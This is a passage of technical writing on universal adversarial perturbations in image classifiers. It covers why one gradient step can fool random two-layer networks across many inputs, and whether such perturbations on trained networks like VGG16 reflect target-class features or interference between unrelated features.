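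Even an untrained network, which has learned no features from data, may be vulnerable to a single perturbation that works on most inputs. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step usually changes the answer of a two-layer network with random weights, because most such networks behave almost linearly over large regions. The theorem covers one input at a time, but a short calculation suggests that the same step can work across inputs. Suppose that each neuron is active only when its weighted input is positive. Two unrelated inputs then each activate about half of the neurons, and about a quarter of all neurons are active for both, so their gradients have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A step that raises the output for one input therefore raises it about half as much for the other, and a somewhat larger step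 should push most inputs to the same answer.

In trained networks, at least some universal perturbations do contain patterns from the target class. The bird heads that Park and colleagues found were also the most effective patches when tested alone. Interference between unrelated features would not predict this. Those perturbations were made for a chosen target class, on a network with ten broad classes. For an untargeted pattern such as the "brain coral" one on VGG16, researchers could compare the internal features it activates with those activated by photographs of brain coral. If the two sets hardly overlapped, interference would be the better explanation.
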